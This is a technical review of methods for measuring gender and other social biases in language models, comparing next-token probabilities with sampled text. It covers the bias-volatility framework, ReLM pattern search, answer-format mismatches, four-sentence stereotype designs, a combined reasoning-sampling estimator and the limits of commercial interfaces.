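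BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, scored 0.55. The paper reports this result as not significant (p = 0.06), but its test compares average log-probabilities, not the share of pairs. If the researchers used all 1,163 pairs and the pairs were independent, a share of 0.55 would be 3.4 standard errors above 0.5. The share gives slight and strong preferences the same weight, and it can reflect how common the words are as well as how the model treats the group.

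### Average bias and variation between contexts

A model's preference can change with the wording of the prompt, even when each probability is exact. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Volatility*, developed a framework that separates a model's average preference from its variation between contexts. (They use "stereotype distribution" to mean the spread of stereotype scores over contexts, not the probabilities of different attributes.)

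To find realistic contexts, the researchers collected sentences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and reduced them to templates such as "The [occupation] said that [gendered word]". They weighted each template by how often it occurred. The most common were "said that" (2,142 occurrences) and "stated that" (856). They then inserted 120 occupations and separately added up the model's probabilities for lists of male words ("he", "his", "uncle") and female words ("she", "her", "aunt"). They rescaled the two totals to sum to 1.

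The framework compares each probability p(c) in context c with the value p* that an unbiased model would give:

s(c) = p(c)/p* − 1

For two genders, p* is 0.5. The risk in one context is the larger of the two genders' scores, which equals |2p(c) − 1| if p(c) is the probability of a male word. It is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 if it is certain of either gender. For each occupation, the framework then calculates

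overall risk = average over contexts of |2p(c) − 1|

bias risk = |2 × (average over contexts of p(c)) − 1|

volatility risk = overall risk − bias risk

and averages the results over all occupations.

In their slides on the framework, Liu and colleagues give an example in which a female word has a probability of 88% after "The nurse found that", and a male word has a probability of 97% after "The nurse announced that". The risks in these contexts are 0.76 and 0.94, so the overall risk would be 0.85 if they were the only two contexts and had equal weight. The model would look almost neutral on average, with a 54.5% probability of a male word, so the bias risk would be only 0.09 and the volatility risk 0.76.

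Such reversals had little effect on the totals for the twelve models that the paper tested, six of which appear below.

| Model | Overall risk | Bias risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.001 |
| XLNet | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.017 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.008 |
| GPT-2 | 0.416 | 0.396 | 0.020 |
| ALBERT | 0.329 | 0.253 | 0.076 |
| BERT | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.003 |

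All the models except ALBERT leaned male for most occupations, though not for some, such as nurse, stylist and dietitian. Liu and colleagues conclude that bias risk is the main source of discrimination risk. They also found higher overall risk for better-paid occupations.

Part of the first conclusion follows from the formulas. With two genders, volatility risk is above zero only if the preferred gender changes between contexts. Suppose a model gives male words a probability of 60% in one context and 100% in another. The risks in the two contexts are 0.2 and 1, so the overall risk is their average, 0.6. The average probability is 80%, which also gives a bias risk of 0.6. Volatility risk is therefore zero, even though the probabilities differ by 40 percentage points.

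Reducing average bias can also increase volatility risk without making the model less consistent. If male words have probabilities of 70% and 90% in two contexts, the bias risk is 0.6 and the volatility risk is 0. If training lowers both probabilities by 30 points, to 40% and 60%, the bias risk falls to 0 and the volatility risk rises to 0.2, even though the gap between the contexts is still 20 points.

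This may explain several of the paper's other findings. The chat versions of three Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained further with human feedback, had lower bias risk and higher volatility risk than the base versions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such training corrects prejudice but leaves the model capricious. Bias risk rose and volatility risk fell when Llama 2 was trained on toxic text. The same happened as model size increased across GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, although those families also differ in training data. Reporting the standard deviation of p(c) as well would show whether consistency really changed.

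The scores also depend on who the gendered word refers to. In "The nurse said that he", "he" may be a patient, but the framework counts the word as evidence that the model associates nurses with men.

### Searching a set of strings with ReLM

Listing every relevant string by hand is impractical when an attribute can be worded in many ways. Kuchnik and colleagues built ReLM to let researchers describe the strings with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. In their test of gender and fields of study, one pattern covers both prompts and all ten fields.

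ReLM first converts the pattern into an automaton, a graph in which each path from start to finish spells out one permitted string. Because language models work with tokens, ReLM then adds a shortcut wherever a series of letters matches a token. GPT-2 can generate "The" in four ways: as one token, as "Th" and "e", as "T" and "he", or as three separate letters. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, always uses the single token, called the canonical encoding, but about 2% of GPT-2 XL's unprompted samples contained non-canonical encodings.

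The program can either search this graph for the most probable strings or sample paths from it at random. To find the most probable strings, it treats −log p as the length of each step and searches for the shortest paths. With top-k sampling, it removes every step whose token is not among the k most likely, along with every string that includes that step.

Kuchnik and colleagues ran several versions of the gender test on GPT-2 XL, sampling 5,000 strings per gender, and used a chi-squared test to check for differences between the genders in each version.

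| Version | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical encodings, with a prompt | women: medicine, social sciences, art; men: computer science, information systems, engineering | 10⁻²²⁹ |
| All encodings, without a prompt | mostly art for both genders | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Canonical encodings, with a prompt and one-character edits | a peak at art for both genders; direction reversed for art and business | 10⁻⁵⁴ |

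In the first version, the sampled frequencies closely matched the exact conditional probabilities, as expected, because the standard error with 5,000 samples is at most 0.7 percentage points. The researchers could therefore have calculated the same result without sampling.

All three versions show a highly significant difference between the genders, but they differ on which fields the model associates with women or men. In the second version, the program was ten times as likely to sample a non-canonical encoding of "trained" as the canonical one. That encoding made words that share letters with "art", such as "artificial", more likely. Adding the prompt while still allowing all encodings also gave a flat distribution with many completions on art.

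The second result may reflect the sampling method more than the model's usual output. Non-canonical encodings are rare in free generation, but a program that must follow a pattern can choose a short token that usually begins another word and then have to complete a permitted word instead, as in the "computer science" example. Without a check that the word ends, the program also counts the beginning of "artificial" as "art".

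The edits in the third version resemble typing errors, which real prompts often contain. The reversals for art and business are therefore a stronger reason not to draw conclusions from one exact wording.

Adamson and Song repeated the test with a smaller sample and again found that women were associated with medicine and men with computer science. The gender gap in computer science was larger with a prompt than without one.

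ReLM can also check whether truncation blocks every listed form of an insult. Kuchnik and colleagues took sentences containing any of six insults from a web-text dataset, cut them off before the insult, and searched for it among the continuations that top-k allows with k = 40. They found a match for about 2.5 times as many prompts when they allowed other encodings and one-character edits as when they searched only for the canonical spelling. Some of the matches were not insults, because a single edit can turn an insult into a harmless word.

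### The cost in forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. Generating 50 tokens takes 50 passes, while calculating the probability of a given 50-token text takes one. During generation, programs usually store earlier results so that each new pass processes only one token.

| Quantity | From logits | By sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun shares after one prompt | 1 pass | about 2,700 generations for a standard error of 1 point |
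| Gendered words for 120 occupations in ten contexts | 1,200 passes | 30,000 generations at 25 per prompt |
| Ten fields of study for two genders | at most 20 passes | 10,000 generations in the ReLM test |
| One 50-token text with a probability of 0.1% | 1 pass | about 100,000 generations for a relative error of 10% |

The sampling figures in the first two rows matter mainly to researchers who have to request each generation separately, because a program that has the next-token distribution can draw any number of next tokens from it without running the model again. A model that generates text from left to right needs two passes for each sentence pair in *AfriStereo*, or 2,326 in total.

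Searching can also be faster than sampling when researchers want to find many different strings. When Kuchnik and colleagues looked for real web addresses that GPT-2 XL had memorized, ReLM found them 15 times as fast as the best sampling setup, partly because it never produced the same address twice. Adamson and Song measured a speedup of about 10 times with a tenth as many samples.

The advantage shrinks when an attribute can take too many forms to list. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token text has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Ignoring such variants can hide much of what a model does. For 1.42% of the tested Wikipedia passages, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had at least a 0.1% probability of reproducing the passage exactly. The share rose to 2.57% when the researchers also counted close variants.

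A beam search can find matching texts without listing every version. The sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true probability, so it is a guaranteed lower bound. In one example with a probability of about 1%, this sum was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, while 20 texts sampled directly included no match.

The method works well for memorized text because a few continuations hold much of the probability. Descriptions of a person as a nurse may be spread over many more wordings, which would loosen the bound. Lower bounds are also not enough to measure a disparity. If a search shows that a model insults one group at least 5% of the time and another at least 3% of the time, the model could still insult the second group more often.

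## Where logits fall short, and how to combine them with sampling

A probability read from the logits is exact, but it describes only one token at one position in one text. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as how often a chat model writes an engineer as a man. Most objections to logit-based tests concern this difference in scope. Sampling part of the text and reading the probability at a better position addresses several of them.

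### When the words have almost no probability

A base model given the sentence "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." continues the passage, and the next word may well be "She" or "He". An instruction-tuned model treats the sentence as a message and replies to it. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) had to allow for this difference in *Guilt by Association*, which studies semantic leakage, the tendency of irrelevant words in a prompt to influence what a model writes. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may write that he drives a school bus.

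The researchers collected 124 concepts with gender stereotypes, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. In the direct condition, a person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the person only walks past the store. They added up the next-token probabilities of female words and of male words after each sentence, calculated the log-odds, and subtracted the log-odds after a neutral control sentence. Positive values in the table are shifts toward the stereotyped gender.

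| Base model | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 |

On average, the direct sentences multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 and the indirect ones by about 1.9. The first-token distribution was therefore already skewed, even when the person had no connection with the store.

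The test used only base models because tuned models gave these words negligible probability at that position, so their log-odds would have described replies that users almost never receive.

To include tuned models, Chen and colleagues added a question about the person's gender, or the words "The gender of the person is likely", and sampled ten answers per prompt from nine models. In the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect shift was 73% of the direct one, compared with 81% when measured from logits. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the prompts and models differed, but with both methods, a concept's mere presence produced most of the effect.

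*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that a tuned model can put nearly all its probability on one opening token. On a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995, and the 20th most likely about 3 in 10 million. The base version spread probability more widely. Forcing the tuned model to start with a less likely token barely changed its accuracy, so the opening token indicated little about the answer that followed.

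Tuned models can still be suitable for logit tests if the prompt calls for one of the words of interest as the next word. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), which used candidate words such as "red" and "blue", tuned models put almost all their probability on the candidates.

Another way to reach such a position is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues tested this on eight tuned models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. They started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities of the option letters. Average accuracy rose by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points, depending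 on the model. However, Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Prefilling also changes what a bias test measures. Suppose a model declines to guess a stranger's gender 90% of the time, answers "female" 8% of the time and "male" 2%. After the prefilled words "The person is probably", it might give "female" a probability of 80%. That figure describes the model's associations once it has begun to guess, but without the prefill only 8% of users who ask the question would see that answer. Because prefilling can bypass refusals, researchers who use it should also report how often the model refuses without it.

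### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

Many tests ask a multiple-choice question and take the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked whether models would write the same answer. Six tuned models were given 414 opinion-survey questions, each with the options in ten different orders, and a trained classifier identified the option chosen in each written reply.

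The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

Refusals account for part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions and every MMLU question about moral scenarios. A method that always picks the most likely letter can assign an answer to a question the model would refuse.

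Cappelletti and colleagues describe two other causes. A reply may begin with words instead of an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". It may also begin with a letter that is not the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) tested which kind of answer is more stable by shuffling the options in MMLU questions. It measured the entropy of each model's choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same answer.

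| Model | Mismatch | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Mistral usually started its reply with the option letter, and the answers read from its first-token probabilities were as stable as its written answers. For the other models, the written answers were more stable. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space and Gemma often starts with "Answer:", so the researchers also read the probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

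These mismatch rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and may not apply to current ones. The causes still matter for any model that refuses to answer or begins its response with an introduction.

Even when the letter comes first, its probability may partly reflect a preference for the label. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested twelve open models and found a moderate tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. In a bias test, such a model could reject a stereotype for reasons unrelated to the group.

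Their correction averages each option's log-probability over about 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly balanced, and subtracts that average from later results. On one set of reading questions, it raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 59.0% to 87.9%. But when a correction calculated for one model or prompt format was applied to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Questions about opinions and stereotypes often have no correct answers to balance, so bias researchers need a different control, such as also asking about the opposite statement.

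### When one group gets both opposite attributes

Paired sentences have a similar weakness. A common test compares the probability of an attribute after two groups, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, show that replacing the attribute with its opposite can leave the same group ahead. They divide the log-probability of the attribute by its number of tokens, and report these values for the Llama 3.1 8B base model:

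| | good at math | bad at math |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The first column suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math, and the second suggests that it associates them with being bad at it. This happens because both phrases are more likely after "Girls" than after "Boys". Across nine models and four languages, the researchers found such contradictions for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested.

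Their remedy uses all four sentences and subtracts one difference from the other:

score = [x(boys) − x(girls)] − [y(boys) − y(girls)]

where x is the value for the stereotyped attribute and y the value for its opposite. In the example, the score is −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. It is positive, so once the general preference for "Girls" cancels out, the model associates boys with being good at math. The score looks small because it is an average per token. If each phrase has four tokens, the odds of "good" over "bad" are about 1.8 times as high for boys as for girls.

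The four-sentence design also addresses a weakness in *AfriStereo*, which compared opposite attributes for one group. "Caring" may be more likely than "uncaring" after any group's name, and detecting this requires a second group.

Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average over many stereotypes, so Stepanova and colleagues also offer a measure without a sign. For each group g, they calculate the share of the stereotyped attribute,

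q(g) = exp(x(g)) / [exp(x(g)) + exp(y(g))]

and then the mutual information between group and attribute, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. If q̄ is the average share over K groups, it is

I = (1/K) Σ_g [q(g) log₂(q(g)/q̄) + (1 − q(g)) log₂((1 − q(g))/(1 − q̄))]

Mutual information is 0 when all groups have the same share, and it cannot exceed 1. In the example, the shares are 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, which gives about 0.001. The researchers recommend the signed score for single stereotypes and mutual information for comparing models or languages.

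Neither measure removes the effect of wording. The researchers generated up to 20 paraphrases per stereotype, split them randomly in half, and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7. The method also requires an attribute with a clear opposite and a sentence that names the group first.

### When short tests don't predict longer text

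Even a well-designed short test may not predict bias in the text that people ask models to write. Lum and colleagues tested this with their RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluations. The published version of their study (2025) compares a standard short test with the bedtime stories, personas and English exercises described earlier.

For the short test, Lum and colleagues used prompts such as "accountant is" for 40 occupations. They added up the next-word probabilities for lists of male and female words and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. They ran this test on seven tuned models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM). They used GPT-4 and Mixtral only in the longer tasks because they could not get next-word probabilities for those two models.

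The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task. Besides neutrality and skew, the study uses a "stereotype" metric, which is the share of results that match an occupation's majority gender minus the share that go against it.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
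| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. On all three metrics, the short test ranked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the least biased of the three sizes. That model was the least biased in three of the nine combinations of task and metric, the number expected from picking a size at random.

Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The researchers' comparison across the 40 occupations gives stronger evidence. It covered the Llama 2 models and averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, and the correlations were still low.

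These results are evidence against short tests more than against logits. Sampling the next word after "accountant is" many times would give the same probabilities and the same poor predictions. Gendered words may also be rare at that position, particularly in chat models. The longer tasks hardly predicted one another either, with average rank correlations of 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises.

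Answer format can change a result even when researchers use only sampling. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same questions to three tuned models as multiple choice, as agreement scales and as open questions, and sampled ten answers each time. The format changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed rankings. In one example, a boy fears failing math while a girl finds the class too easy. Asked who is bad at math, Gemma 3 chose "Undetermined" from a list of options but wrote "The boy" when answering freely.

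*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared probabilities with generated text more directly, in tests of whether models use a person's stated pronouns. The probability test filled a blank with each of four pronouns and checked which made the passage most likely. The generation test checked the first pronoun the model wrote. The two tests disagreed in 20.2% of cases across six open models and three datasets.

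That figure overstates the conflict between the methods, because the researchers compared the most likely pronoun with the pronoun in a single random generation. If a model gives the correct pronoun a probability of 80%, it will always pass the probability test but fail the generation test 20% of the time, even though both tests reflect the same distribution.

The correlation between the two tests was close to zero when the probability test used ready-made sentences from one dataset, but between 0.40 and 0.76 when it used sentences that the models had written themselves. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the words after the blank originally followed the pronoun that the model chose. Still, the difference is a reason to read probabilities inside text that the model would write.

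Two of the researchers also read 2,400 generated texts and found problems that a test that checks only one pronoun would miss. Some texts used the wrong pronoun only later. Others avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, and still others called someone who uses "he" a girl.

### Tone and toxicity need whole texts

No single position in a text gives the probability that the text will be toxic. That probability is a sum over every possible text x:

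P(toxic | prompt) = Σₓ P(x | prompt) × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a toxic text and 0 otherwise, as in importance sampling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Individual words don't settle the matter either. After "The man was known for his", the word "violent" could lead to "violent crimes" or to "violent opposition to slavery".

Researchers therefore have to sample texts to measure toxicity, sentiment or regard. Logits can still help with narrower questions, such as how often a model uses words from a list of insults. If each insult is one token, a researcher can add up the probability of a listed word at every position in a sampled text. The average of this total over many texts estimates the expected number of listed words per text, and it is above zero even if none of the sampled texts contains one. This method misses insults that use only ordinary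 words.

### Sampling the reasoning and reading the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The logits after the prompt then give the probability of the first word of the reasoning, not of the answer. The probability of an answer a is a sum over all reasoning texts r:

P(a | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(a | prompt, r)

There are far too many reasoning texts to list, so some sampling is unavoidable. The usual method samples the reasoning and the answer n times and counts the answers. A combined method samples only the reasoning:

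1. Sample a reasoning text from the model and stop just before the answer.
2. Read the probability of answer a at that point from the logits, and call it pᵢ.
3. Repeat n times and average the values of pᵢ.

On average, this gives the correct probability, because each reasoning text appears in the sample as often as the model would write it. Both the reasoning and the answer must use the decoding settings under study. With top-p sampling, for example, the researcher has to apply the same truncation to the answer's probabilities.

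To compare the errors, let p be the overall probability of the answer and pᵣ its probability after reasoning text r. The variance of one sampled answer has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵣ) + E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)]

The first part comes from differences between reasoning texts and the second from drawing an answer at random after each one. Reading the probability removes the second part:

variance by counting = (Var(pᵣ) + E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)]) / n

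variance by the combined method = Var(pᵣ) / n

Because pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) is never negative, the combined method never has higher variance than counting. Statisticians call this kind of improvement Rao–Blackwellization. The formula has the same structure as Miller's, with reasoning texts in place of prompts.

The gain depends on how uncertain the answer remains after the reasoning. In the table, a model answers "female" 60% of the time overall, and a researcher samples 25 reasoning texts.

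| Probability of "female" after the reasoning | Standard error, counting | Standard error, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 60% after every text | 9.8 points | 0 |
| 40% after half of the texts, 80% after the rest | 9.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 98% after 60% of the texts, 3% after the rest | 9.8 points | 9.3 points |
| 100% after 60% of the texts, 0% after the rest | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |

In the second row, counting would need 150 samples to match the combined method's 25. In the last row, the reasoning already fixes the answer, so reading the answer's probability adds nothing. This may be common, because a reasoning text often ends by stating its conclusion. A researcher can check for this with a small pilot. If nearly all the values of pᵢ are close to 0 or 1, only sampling more reasoning texts will reduce the error. When the logits are available, the combined method takes almost no extra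 computation, because the model already calculates them to write the answer.

The same method works for other text that comes before an answer, such as "Sure" or "I believe the answer is". Counting this text as part of r avoids the mismatch between first tokens and written answers. A sampled refusal contributes a probability of zero to every option.

Researchers can also combine logits with sampling in realistic writing tasks. For a bedtime story about an engineer, a researcher could sample the story, find the first word that reveals the character's gender, and read the probabilities of the male and female words at that position. The researcher would then rescale them to sum to 1, because the position was selected for having a gendered word. With probabilities of 0.12 for "girl" and 0.08 for "boy", the story would count as 60% female, whichever word was sampled. Reading the probabilities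 at a later pronoun would add little, because after "girl" the model will almost always write "she".

### What commercial interfaces allow

The combined method needs the answer's probability, which some leading commercial models don't provide. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. The model controls when and how much it reasons before answering, and the interface returns an error if a developer tries to turn reasoning off or prefill the reply.

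Anthropic gave developers more control over earlier versions of Claude. Its documentation from 2025 shows a multiple-choice question with the prefilled reply "The best answer is (", the technique that Cappelletti and colleagues tested. Developers could also set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. LiteLLM, a tool that gives different companies' models a common interface, does not list log-probabilities among the OpenAI-style settings it supports for Anthropic's models.

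For GPT-5.4, OpenAI let developers set temperature and top-p and request log-probabilities only when reasoning was turned off, with the reasoning effort at "none". According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 also accepts temperature and top-p at that setting, while reasoning models generally accept neither. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", but not "none". If the same rule applies to GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers can't get log-probabilities from it or change its temperature or top-p.

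If log-probabilities are available only with reasoning turned off, they describe a different distribution from the one that produces the answers users of the reasoning model see. They may also be incomplete. For example, OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If "he" is not among them, its probability is at most that of the 20th token. This upper bound may be precise enough when the 20th token is very unlikely.

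An outside evaluator can still sample answers under the provider's fixed settings and count them. This measures what users of the interface receive, and the earlier formulas give its sampling error. The four-sentence design also works with counts if the evaluator asks about both groups and both attributes.

Asking the model to estimate its own probabilities is unreliable, because its estimate of how often it would write "she" is another generated answer. Open models give full access to logits, which can be combined with sampling, but the results apply only to those models.

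Providers could run the combined method on their models and publish the average probabilities for a set of prompts that outsiders choose. They would not have to release the models' weights, reasoning texts or log-probabilities of individual answers.
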